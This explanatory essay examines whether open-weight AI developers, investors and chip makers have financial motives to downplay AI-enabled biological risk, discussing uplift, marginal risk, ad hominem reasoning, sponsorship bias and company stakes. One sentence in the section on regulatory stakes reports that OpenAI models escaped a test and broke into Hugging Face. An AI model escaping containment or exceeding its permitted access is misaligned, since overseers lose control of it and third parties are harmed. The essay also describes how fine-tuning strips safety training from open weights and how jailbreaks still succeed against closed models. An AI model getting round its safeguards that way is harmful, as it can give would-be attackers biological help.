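# Incentives to downplay AI-enabled biological risk among open-weight developers and investors

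## Open-weight models, biological misuse and the people who disagree about them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. For several years researchers and governments have worried that AI might help someone make a biological weapon, and American legislators have written several bills partly to address that danger. Companies that publish open-weight models, and the investors and chip makers who profit from them, have often answered that the danger is small or unproven. Critics reply that these companies would lose money if lawmakers took the danger seriously. The companies' defenders say the critics have financial motives too, and some critics do sell closed models that compete with open-weight ones.

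### What a company releases when it releases weights

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns a question into an answer. Developers set the weights through training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for the leading models, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped produce. Whoever has the weights has the product of that spending in a file that anyone can copy.

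With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's machines. Users reach the model through a chat window or programming interface, so the developer can monitor traffic, block requests, close accounts or take the model offline. Some developers let customers train a closed model further, but only on the developer's servers. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights on a public site, where people can download them and run the model on their own hardware without asking or telling anybody.

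People often call these models "open source", which overstates how open they are. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that many developers who publish weights withhold the training data or the code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but not rebuild it. Licences may also forbid certain uses, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that such terms deter many people. They cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

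There are good reasons to publish weights. A hospital can run a model in its own building and keep patients' records there. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, and speakers of a small language who can't afford to train a model from scratch can adapt an existing one. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, estimated that open-weight models can be up to 50 times cheaper for many routine tasks. Even Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which does not publish its models' weights, wrote in July 2026 that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good".

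### No recall, and safeguards that come off

A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can repair it for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but users have to choose to switch. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete the old file, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle for casual users, but copies survive on private machines and elsewhere online, so a determined person can still get one. Both sides of the debate over restrictions accept this. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions, grants that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control", and Amodei makes the same point in arguing for mandatory tests before release.

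Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Developers train some of them into the model, so that it declines certain requests. Others are built around the model, such as filters that check questions and answers, and monitoring for suspicious patterns of use. Filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they are not included when the weights are released. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek acknowledged this in a risk policy of December 2026. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that before publishing any model the company will test it without those protections.

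A model's trained-in refusals are part of its released weights, but anyone who has the weights can change how the model behaves, including what it refuses. The ability to make such changes is a large part of why people want open weights. Bengio and colleagues judge safeguards much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for a harmless purpose.

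The contrast between open and closed models is easily overstated. People also get closed models to answer questions they should refuse, and Bengio and colleagues report that these attacks still succeed at a high rate. Thieves could steal closed weights, though no confirmed theft was publicly known by December 2025. Developers of open models can also keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, a protection that is hard to remove. According to Bengio and colleagues, this is ten times more effective against later tampering than defences added after training, though it may make the model less useful for legitimate purposes. Weak protection in an open release is therefore at least partly the developer's choice, and developers differ considerably in how much protection they add.

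### The biological worry

Making a biological weapon takes skills that few people have. The fear is that an AI model could supply some of them to an untrained person by explaining a procedure in plain words or working out why an experiment failed. Much of the information is already in print, but a novice may not find or understand it, and making a weapon also takes practical know-how that people normally learn in the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. In 2025 several large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons.

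With trained biologists, the concern is more that AI could help them design biological agents than that it could give them instructions, and it is a concern for further in the future. Researchers have used a model trained on biological data to generate a heavily modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. General-purpose models can now operate such specialised tools for users. Specialists still disagree about whether AI mainly makes existing experts faster or enables people to do work they could not have started without it.

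Even with an AI model's help, an attacker must still obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures by hand. Some experts argue that these steps remain a serious problem for novices. This is hard to test because laws and treaties restrict realistic trials, so researchers use harmless tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Their results so far have been mixed.

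### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with help than without it. Suppose a hundred amateurs try to build a wooden canoe using library books and the internet, and ten build one that floats. Another hundred have the same resources and can also phone an experienced boatbuilder, and twenty-five succeed. The boatbuilder's uplift is fifteen canoes per hundred attempts. Uplift studies of AI make the same kind of comparison, with a laboratory task instead of the canoe and an AI model instead of the boatbuilder.

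Now suppose the boatbuilder already takes calls from anyone for free, and a slightly better one sets up in the same town. Of a hundred amateurs who call the newcomer, 27 succeed. Ten would have succeeded with books alone, and 25 with the help already available in town. The newcomer's uplift is therefore 17 over books alone, but only two over the existing help. For a dangerous task, the smaller figure corresponds to marginal risk, which is the risk a model's release adds to what search engines, textbooks and existing models already make possible.

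Much of the disagreement over open weights is about which of these figures a regulator should consider. Defenders of open release tend to prefer the marginal one, with some justification, because withholding a model achieves little if people can already download an equivalent. Bengio and colleagues treat marginal risk as one workable approach but warn that small increases add up. If ten more boatbuilders arrive and each adds two canoes, the town's successes rise from twenty-seven per hundred to forty-seven, although no single boatbuilder made much difference.

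The baseline for judging how much risk an open model adds can also be disputed. If a closed model's safeguards block requests for help with biological misuse, a malicious user gains far more from an open model without safeguards than a comparison of the two models' capabilities would suggest. Whether the closed model belongs in the baseline depends on how well its safeguards hold.

### The parties

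Meta was for years the most prominent open-weight developer. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, recalls that the open models people discussed were once almost always Meta's Llamas, before the company recently moved towards keeping its strongest models closed. Mistral, in Paris, is the best-known European developer. Nvidia also publishes open models, but it mainly sells the chips that other developers' models run on. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI with its Kimi models, Z.ai with GLM, and the technology group Alibaba with Qwen.

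Two investors come up repeatedly. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a venture capital firm with stakes in many AI companies. Y Combinator funds large numbers of start-ups at their earliest stage, and many of them build on models that other companies have trained. Both firms signed the July 2026 letter, as did Nvidia, Meta and Mistral. None of the four Chinese developers is among the 25 organisations listed on it, so most of those who defend open weights in Washington do not make the strongest open-weight models.

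Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible, with few restrictions on developers. Some have no financial stake in it, while others are investors. In 2023, Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, published a manifesto in this spirit.

The other side includes safety organisations, such as the non-profit Center for AI Safety, and the closed laboratories, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The laboratories take different positions. OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google signed the 2026 letter and that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to decline. Some observers then accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open weights to protect its business, according to PPC Land (2026). Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban, and that it wanted the same safety tests for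 all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

### How far behind open models are

The best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 as examples. They trail the best closed models by several months, though the gap depends on the test. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI found that the leading open models had been four months behind on average since January, based on an index that combines many benchmarks. The October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts the lag at six to seven months for hacking and related skills. Hedlin cites a British government estimate from July of four to seven months for the same skills.

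These figures may make open models look slightly better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison across 17 benchmarks, gives a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. A likely reason is that public questions end up in training data, or that developers tune their models to them. If so, the gap on private tests is the better estimate.

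These measurements track general ability rather than biology in particular. Even with a ten-month lag, the best open models of December 2026 would match the general ability of closed models from early 2026, which came out after the 2025 models for which closed developers first judged extra biological safeguards necessary. Today's open models may still contain less knowledge of dangerous biology, since a developer can filter that material out of the training data. But the claim that open models are too weak to matter was much easier to make in 2024 than it is now.

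### The policy fights

The disagreement has come to a head whenever American lawmakers or officials considered acting:

- In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.
- In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for up to ten years, and the Senate struck the moratorium out.
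- Later in 2025 California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act became law, both of them mainly requiring large developers to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents.
- In 2026 the release of Kimi K3 and talk of US action against Chinese models set off the dispute over open weights, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) recounted.

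Many of those who called the biological danger exaggerated or unproven during these fights had money at stake. They may have been protecting it, or they may have honestly found the thin and contested evidence unconvincing, or both. Even if someone could establish a speaker's motive, that would not show how much a model helps a would-be attacker.

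## What an interest can and cannot show about a claim

A motive critique is an argument that a claim deserves less trust because its speaker profits when others believe it. Critics of the open-weight companies make this kind of argument often, but they seldom spell it out. In full, the charge has four parts:

1. These speakers gain if others believe the biological risk is low.
2. They present the risk as lower than the evidence supports.
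3. They do so because of what they stand to gain.
4. Listeners should therefore give less weight to what they say.

The advice to listeners depends on much less than the full argument above. If a car dealer tells every customer that the car is sound, and every car on the lot happens to be sound, the dealer has never exaggerated and may believe every word. A buyer still learns almost nothing from the assurance, because the dealer would have said the same about a wreck. To discount it, the buyer needs to know only that the dealer profits from the sale and that dealers tend to praise good and bad cars alike.

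A legislator can reasonably give an AI company's reassurance little weight without showing that the company understated the risk. But the legislator does need evidence that companies in that position offer reassurance whether or not it is true. An interest alone doesn't establish this, because some people report honestly even when doing so goes against their interests.

An accusation of bad faith requires much more evidence than an interest alone. The accuser has to show that the speaker had an interest, put the risk below what the evidence supported, and did so because of that interest. A company might understate a risk through carelessness rather than for profit. Even when profit explains the error, the speaker may have been sincerely mistaken, so the accuser also needs some sign that the speaker knew better.

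Accusers also have to judge a claim by evidence about the models it described. Someone who said in 2024 that chatbots added little to a good library may have been right about the chatbots of that year and wrong about later ones. Defenders of open weights often talk about the models people can download today, while their critics worry about models a year or two away, so each side can think the other dishonest even when both are right.

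### Why an interested speaker might call the risk small

Accusers usually have deception in mind, meaning that the speaker believes the danger is serious but says otherwise. A public statement rarely reveals this. Stronger evidence would be a conflict between what the speaker says in public and what it says or does in private, such as an internal test report that contradicts a press release, or precautions that make no sense if the company believes what it tells legislators.

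In motivated reasoning, the speaker sincerely thinks the risk is small, but has reached that view by judging unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence. An executive might object that a study that found uplift had too few participants, then cite an equally small study that found none. Another sign is an opinion that changes when the speaker's financial interest changes. If a firm stops publishing weights and its leaders soon become more worried about the danger, without any new evidence, their interest probably shaped either the old view or the new one.

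Sometimes the opinion comes before the interest. People who think the danger is overblown are more likely to join or fund a company that publishes weights, and people who think it is grave are more likely to go elsewhere. A company can therefore fill up with sceptics even if none of them changed their mind for money. Dates help to identify this kind of selection, because these sceptics held the view before taking the job or buying the shares and keep it after leaving. Selection also makes agreement among fifty employees weak evidence for their view, because the company attracted people who already agreed.

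A developer or investor who downplays the risk may also sincerely believe it is low, since the evidence on AI and biological weapons is thin enough for careful people to read it differently. If so, some researchers with no financial stake should hold the same view for similar reasons. The developer or investor should also be able to name a result that would change their mind, and should change it if that result appears. Failing to do so is weaker evidence of a financial motive than it may seem, because people with no financial stake also refuse to change their minds.

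One person can fit several of these descriptions. A founder might start as a sincere sceptic, grow attached to the view once the company depends on it, and eventually approve a statement that overstates what they believe. Outsiders can often find dates and double standards on the public record, but private documents mostly come out through lawsuits and leaks. A lack of proof that a company lied is therefore only weak evidence that it was honest.

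### The forms downplaying takes

Downplaying a risk means presenting it as smaller than one's evidence supports. The crudest way is to make a false statement, such as announcing that tests found nothing of concern when they had found something. Anyone who obtains the results can prove the statement false, so this is dangerous for the speaker and probably rare.

A speaker can cite evidence selectively without saying anything false, by accurately describing the studies that found no uplift and leaving out the ones that found some. To catch this, a reader has to know what else researchers had published by then and judge whether a fair summary would have included it.

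A company can also test its model, find something worrying and say nothing. Its silence is hard to interpret in biology, because a full account of the test might help an attacker. That risk justifies withholding the details of a procedure much more than it justifies withholding an overall score or the fact that the model did well. Readers can fairly ask whether a company withheld only what would have been dangerous to publish.

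Finally, a developer can avoid testing its model and then truthfully say that it knows of no evidence that the model is dangerous. This case is awkward for the definition of downplaying because the developer has little evidence available. The developer downplays the risk if it offers the lack of evidence as reassurance without mentioning that it ran no tests. A small company that can't afford biologists and says so is not downplaying the risk.

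### The logical objection to motive critiques

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by its origin instead of its content. When the judgment rests on the speaker's self-interest, it is called a circumstantial *ad hominem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of industrialists whose own studies show that their factories pollute within the legal limits. The studies may be sound even if critics dismiss them as self-serving.

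C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for assuming that an opponent is wrong and going straight to explaining the error, a habit he thought had taken over public debate. In his story of the word's origin, recounted in A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), a boy called Ezekiel Bulver hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother replies that her husband only says so because he is a man, and the boy concludes that nobody needs to refute anything.

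A critic of an open-weight company makes a mistake by explaining its denials of biological risk through its profits before showing that the denials are wrong, because a company can profit from a claim that is true.

Lewis compared the proper way to test a claim to checking a bank balance. If a man says his accounts show a large sum and a friend suspects wishful thinking, the friend has to go through the figures. Asking why the man made a mistake is useful only if the figures are wrong. This is good advice when the friend can see the accounts, but it helps less when an AI company describes a test it has not published, because outsiders have no figures to check.

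In *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, Krabbe and Walton (1993) discuss an argument in which Wilma says that people exaggerate the problem of acid rain and that fixing it would cost too much. Bob points out that she is a director of a coal company, which she had not mentioned. Krabbe and Walton think Bob's point is useful because it gives everyone a reason for doubt, and Wilma now owes them an answer. They also warn that listeners easily mistake a point like Bob's for a refutation.

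Wilma must be able to give that answer. She could admit that a coal director would be expected to hold her view, then point to an independent agency that investigated and agreed with her. If Bob insisted that no coal director could ever judge acid rain fairly, no evidence she produced would help her. Krabbe and Walton call this poisoning the well, and they consider it always a fallacy in a discussion meant to settle a disagreement.

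They also notice that Wilma can be criticised whichever side she takes. If she called acid rain a serious problem, people could ask why she helps to run a coal company. Open-weight developers are in much the same position. A developer that calls the biological danger small seems to be protecting its business, but if it calls the danger large, it has to explain why it publishes the model. If a critic uses both objections, nothing the developer says can count in its favour.

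Other philosophers come to similar conclusions. Woods argues in *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem* that doubting an opponent's good faith is not a logical mistake as long as the doubt is provisional. Hitchcock goes further in *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* and argues that the fallacy does not exist, because people who point to an opponent's interests seldom mean them as proof that the opponent is wrong.

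Hitchcock gives the example of a 2005 presentation on climate change, in which a slide stated that people with much to lose from new policies backed almost all criticism of climate predictions. When Hitchcock asked what the audience should conclude, the presenter answered that these critics had no scientific interest in the truth. Hitchcock later suggested that the slide was a warning to examine the critics' arguments carefully, and the presenter readily agreed. Hitchcock takes this as support for his view, but the presenter's first answer was an accusation, and he adopted the milder reading only when someone offered it. Audiences may make the same mistake. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that bias can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant.

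### Testimony and arguments

Distinguishing testimony from argument weakens much of the logical objection. A listener accepts testimony on the speaker's word but can examine the reasons given in an argument. Hitchcock likewise distinguishes doubting a statement that rests on someone's say-so from answering an argument.

Suppose an investor argues that restricting American open-weight models would achieve little because equally capable Chinese models are available for download. A listener can check whether those models are available and how they compare with American ones, and the investor's holdings don't affect the answer. But if the same investor says that several biologists, speaking privately, were not worried, the holdings matter a great deal, because the listener is relying on the investor to have asked the right biologists and reported their views fairly.

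Klement argues in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* that it can be legitimate to judge whether a belief is likely to be true from the best explanation of why someone holds it. A virologist's belief that a model is harmless is evidence about the model if she holds it because she tested the model, but very weak evidence if she would have believed it anyway because her employer sells the model.

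Statements usually combine arguments that a listener can check with claims that only the company can confirm. A valid argument may still rest on such a claim. The speaker also chooses which arguments to present, so a listener could check every step, find nothing wrong, and never hear about the studies the speaker left out. If the speaker has a known interest, the listener has a good reason to look for those studies.

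Outside experts can test how well an open-weight model answers biology questions. How much it would help a novice in a laboratory is much harder to test, so people mostly have to take someone's word for it. Krabbe and Walton think questions about credibility are often legitimate when, as here, hard evidence is too scarce to decide the matter.

### How much a denial is worth

Invented numbers can illustrate how large the discount might be. Suppose a listener thinks a certain model has a 30% chance of posing a serious biological risk. Of 1,000 such models, 300 would be dangerous and 700 would not.

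A disinterested expert, who is good but fallible, looks at all the models and judges that 90% of the harmless ones and 20% of the dangerous ones pose no serious risk. That makes 630 correct denials and 60 mistaken ones. Of the 690 models the expert clears, 60 are dangerous, so a denial from this expert should lower the listener's belief in serious risk from 30% to about 9%.

A speaker with a financial interest denies serious risk for 686 of the 700 harmless models (98%) and 255 of the 300 dangerous ones (85%). Since 255 of the 941 denials concern dangerous models, a listener who hears a denial should still put the chance of serious risk at about 27%.

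| Speaker | Denies risk when there is none | Denies risk when there is some | Listener's belief after a denial | Listener's belief after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert | 90% | 20% | 9% | 77% |
| Interested speaker | 98% | 85% | 27% | 76% |
| Speaker who always denies risk | 100% | 100% | 30% | Never warns |

A denial is evidence against a risk only to the extent that the speaker is less likely to make it when the risk is real. The expert is four and a half times as likely to deny a risk that doesn't exist as one that does, while the interested speaker is nearly as likely to deny a real risk as a nonexistent one.

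The interested speaker's rare warnings are much more informative. They cover 45 dangerous models and 14 harmless ones, so a warning should raise the listener's belief that a model is dangerous to about 76%, almost exactly as high as a warning from the disinterested expert would in this example. Such a warning is a statement against interest, because the company is admitting a danger to its own detriment.

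No denial in the table raises belief above the 30% the listener started with. A company's interest in denying a danger gives its denial less weight, but doesn't make the denial evidence of danger. If the company would deny the danger whether or not it existed, the denial should leave listeners exactly as worried as before, though people often think "they would say that" and come away more worried.

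The exception would be a company that issues denials mainly when its own tests have found something alarming. If the interested speaker's two figures were swapped, with denials for 85% of harmless models and 98% of dangerous ones, a denial would raise the listener's belief that a model is dangerous to about 33%. A critic would need evidence of when the company issues denials to show that this is happening, because the fact that it profits from them is not enough.

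The result depends heavily on the invented 85%. If the interested speaker denied only half of the real dangers, a denial would lower belief to about 18%, and ignoring it would be a mistake. Nobody has measured how often AI companies deny dangers that turn out to be real, which a listener would need to know to decide how far to discount what they say about biology.

### What drug trials suggest

In medicine, drug companies pay for many trials of their own products and other funders pay for the rest, so researchers can check whether the two groups of trials reach different findings. In Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers that made this comparison for drugs and medical devices. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, these papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

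Studies with industry sponsors were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 of every 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 80 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They could not tell whether sponsorship affected findings about harms, because only four papers had compared them and the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93.

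The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks of method, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received the treatment), so poor methods did not explain the difference. But their conclusions matched their results less often than other studies' conclusions did (ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). Some of the influence therefore seems to come from how people describe the results.

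Another Cochrane review found a similar pattern in systematic reviews, which summarise other people's research. Two studies provided no evidence that authors' financial ties affected the results of their reviews. But across seven studies, authors with such ties were about twice as likely to write conclusions favourable to the treatment (1.98, with an interval of 1.26 to 3.11). A company's statements to a legislature about AI and biology are more like these conclusions than like trial results, which is a reason to expect its interests to affect them.

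It is much less certain how strongly an interest affects a policy letter. A trial has a protocol and a measured outcome, while someone writing a letter can choose the question, the evidence and the wording, which leaves more room for an interest to influence what it says. But readers know that such a letter is advocacy, and opponents will look for mistakes in it, which may make its writers more careful.

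The size of the effect also seems to vary between fields. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the manufacturer had paid for the study. Odds make such gaps look larger than they are. If 60% of independent studies were favourable, these figures would mean that 86% to 92% of sponsored ones were. Even so, the difference is bigger than the one for drugs and devices.

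Applying any of these figures to AI companies raises a further problem. They measure how much more often sponsored studies favour a product, not how often sponsors favour products that don't work. Drug companies may prefer to pay for trials they expect to succeed, in which case part of the gap would exist even if every study were honest. The medical research gives good reason to think that money affects what people conclude, including people who follow sound methods, but a legislator can't use it to work out whether an AI company would deny 85% of real dangers or 50%.

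## What open-weight developers, investors and chip makers stand to lose

Legislators who believe that AI could help someone make a biological weapon may restrict what AI companies release, and restrictions cost money. The critics therefore start from the premise that open-weight developers and their backers gain when others think the risk is low. This is true of most of these developers and backers, but some have far more at stake than others, and a few own shares in closed laboratories that might benefit if the law made open release harder.

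### Why the same rule costs open developers more

Suppose a law forbids the release of any model with dangerous biological knowledge unless its safeguards will last. A closed developer can comply by using filters and monitoring and keep selling the model, though these measures are expensive and will annoy some legitimate biologists. An open-weight developer has to promise that its safeguards will survive retraining by anyone who downloads the model. Nobody can yet promise that, so the law may amount to a ban on publishing the weights of a sufficiently capable model.

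What open-weight developers stand to lose from a safety law depends a good deal on its wording. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data might satisfy a law that requires only reasonable precautions, but probably not one that requires a guarantee. Even a rule that applies the same test to every model can affect developers unequally, because a closed developer whose model fails can retest it with a filter that users can't remove.

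Liability for modified copies would also fall harder on open-weight developers. A closed developer can inspect any version a customer has adapted and refuse to run it. An open-weight developer would be liable for an unknown number of models altered by strangers, a risk that insurers would struggle to price.

People who modify a model may also be liable. In a letter to Senator Scott Wiener, a16z (2024) objected that his bill, California's SB 1047, would cover anyone who modified a large model, however little they spent on it. The firm expected this to affect start-ups in particular, since many adapt open models to save money.

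A company that runs its own model can easily comply with a duty to shut it down, but an open-weight developer cannot once people have downloaded copies, unless the duty covers only the copies the developer controls. Wiener maintained that SB 1047 had this limit, but a16z read the text differently. The firm also worried that start-ups could suddenly lose a model they depend on if the state's attorney general ordered its developer to shut it down. Customers of closed models would face the same problem, and it would probably be worse for them because they have no copy of the model to keep using.

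Other rules burden open and closed developers about equally. Either kind of company can publish a safety plan or report a serious accident. a16z's complaint that start-ups spend most of their money on computing and have little left for lawyers applies to small closed developers too. Open-weight developers therefore have a special reason to resist rules about lasting safeguards, modified copies and shutdowns, but only ordinary business reasons to resist disclosure.

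These companies gain from doubt about biological weapons only to the extent that biological risk motivates legislators to regulate. By the summer of 2026, hacking was at least as prominent a concern. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reported that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. A legislator who stopped worrying about biology would therefore still have had reasons to regulate.

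Biological risk may nevertheless be harder than hacking for defenders of open weights to answer. They can argue that victims of hacking need good models too. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, closed models refused to help, and the company used open ones it could run itself. Defending against a new pathogen is slower, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than repairing software. People who want to keep open release legal therefore have a particular reason to hope that the biological danger is small.

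### Meta's reasons for opening and closing its models

In a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained why the company gave away its Llama models. He wrote that Meta's business did not depend on selling access to AI models, so publishing them did not undercut its revenue as it would a closed developer's. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's technology, as Meta had during years of building iPhone apps under Apple's rules. If many outsiders used Llama, they would also make improvements and tools that Meta could use.

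Zuckerberg stated these commercial reasons openly. They suggest that Meta had less to lose from restrictions than a company that depends on open models for its income. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising and could have kept using Llama privately in its own apps, but it would have lost outsiders' improvements and a means of weakening its rivals. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, describes the benefit of Llama as influence over the wider industry, at a time when competitors earned more by selling access.

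A year after the letter, Zuckerberg was more cautious. He wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025) that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, took this as a hint that Meta might publish less. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its expensive new research group, and kept it closed. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the earlier strategy and reported that Meta's shares rose 6%, though investors may have liked the model rather than the decision to keep it closed.

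Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave a safety reason. He told Bloomberg, in an interview quoted by telecomlive.in, that Muse Spark had "triggered some high risk areas" early in training, "particularly around bio risk". In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable for a model running inside its own Meta AI service. The two statements are compatible, because a model that is safe enough behind a company's filters can still be too dangerous to release with open weights.

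There were also good commercial reasons to close the model. By August 2026 Zuckerberg wrote, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, that rivals copy innovations within months and that even a two-month lead is extremely valuable. A company that believes this has a strong motive not to publish its best model. He also described an auction in which people would pay for more computing power, so his 2024 statement that selling access was other companies' business was no longer quite true.

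The same essay announced that Meta would resume some open releases. Nolan suggests that Meta's recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that openness would set the company apart and give it a political argument for government support. In October, Meta published the weights of a large model, described in its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), after giving this version additional safety training. The licence lets "many developers" use the model for free, which implies that some will have to pay. Meta still wants to keep a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, to itself, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

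Meta's history fits motivated reasoning, since its leaders began to speak of risk in open release at about the time they had reasons to keep their best model private. But Wang pointed to test results, which would be new evidence and a good reason to change course. A cautious company would publish an older model with extra safety training and hold back its newest one, but so would a company protecting its lead. The public record doesn't show which consideration mattered more, and both may have mattered.

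Zuckerberg opposed restricting access to foreign open models, even though a ban on Chinese ones would remove Meta's strongest competitors in open weights. But in the same passages, he asked for looser rules on training data and for the freedom to train models on other models' output. Meta would benefit from both, and an open market in models helps a company that wants to learn from its competitors.

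### Nvidia and the demand for chips

Nvidia's interest is much larger in dollars but much less direct. In the third quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, which ended in October 2026, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion (93%) from data centres. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) gives the usual reason such a company likes open weights, which is that they could increase chip sales by spreading the use of AI.

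This explanation is incomplete, because closed models need chips too. If a law pushed customers from open models to closed ones, Nvidia would lose some sales and gain others. Its total sales might fall, since closed models often cost more and so people would use them less, but outsiders can't easily estimate by how much.

Nvidia's stake in open models also depends on whose chips the models run on. Google designs its own chips and rents them to other companies, including Anthropic, so part of the demand for closed models goes to Nvidia's competitors. Many of the businesses that run open models for customers use Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia has advertised that four of them, Baseten, DeepInfra, Fireworks AI and Together AI, cut their costs by up to a factor of ten by running open models on its Blackwell chips. Having many such buyers also makes Nvidia less dependent on a few large customers that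 can afford to design their own chips.

Open models can also hurt Nvidia. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the year to January 2026, warned shareholders that open-source AI "could reduce demand for our products" if people ran it on competitors' hardware. The danger is realistic, since Meta tuned its October model to run on chips from AMD, Apple and Intel as well as Nvidia's, and advertised that two Apple desktop computers could hold the whole model. Nvidia's enthusiasm for open weights therefore depends on people running them on Nvidia chips, which may be one reason it publishes models itself.

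Nvidia has invested in closed laboratories too. Fortune (2025) reported that it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and had already invested in OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) noted that critics call such deals circular, because companies like OpenAI are also Nvidia's customers. If restrictions on open weights made Anthropic more valuable, Nvidia would share in the gain. But $10 billion is less than a tenth of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue, so expected chip demand probably matters more to the company than its shares in any one laboratory.

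An Nvidia executive who says that open models are safe has a financial interest in that claim. The interest may be smaller than the company's wealth suggests, because Nvidia could prosper under almost any of the rules that legislators have discussed.

### Companies that live off other people's weights

Lesser-known hosting companies such as Together AI and Fireworks AI have the most concentrated interest in open models. They earn money by running these models for customers who don't want to manage the hardware. They can't do the same with Claude or the main GPT models, because the owners don't publish the weights. If developers stopped publishing the weights of strong new models, these hosts would have only older ones to offer and would gradually lose customers to closed services.

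Amazon, Google and Microsoft also host open models, and all three offered Meta's October release for download. They stand to lose much less, because they also sell access to closed models and would keep many of the customers who switched from open ones. Microsoft also has large stakes in closed laboratories, including a commitment, reported by Fortune, of up to $5 billion to Anthropic. It still helped lead the industry's July 2026 letter in favour of open weights.

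Mistral gives away some of its models and charges businesses to host, adapt and install them. A bank that wants a model on its own computers may pay Mistral's engineers to set it up even though the weights are free. If the law stopped Mistral from publishing weights, the company could still install models privately, but it would lose the free releases that attract many of its customers. It could also keep selling the stronger models it has kept closed.

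Free weights mainly save start-ups money. A company that sorts medical bills, for example, can adapt an open model and run it for the price of the hardware, without worrying that its supplier will raise prices or launch a competing product. Many start-ups use closed models instead, or both, and would barely be affected by a restriction on open ones. Y Combinator has invested in hundreds of such companies. It probably benefits from cheap models of either kind and from competition between them, so it has a weaker interest in open weights than a firm whose only product is an open model.

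Chinese laboratories publish weights partly to win users abroad. A European company that is unwilling to send its data to a server in China may still run a Chinese model on its own servers. Low prices help too, and Shepard notes that Chinese open models can undercut American rivals even when they are less capable. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, gave a different reason in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He called open source more cultural than commercial, and said it earned the company respect and helped attract talented people.

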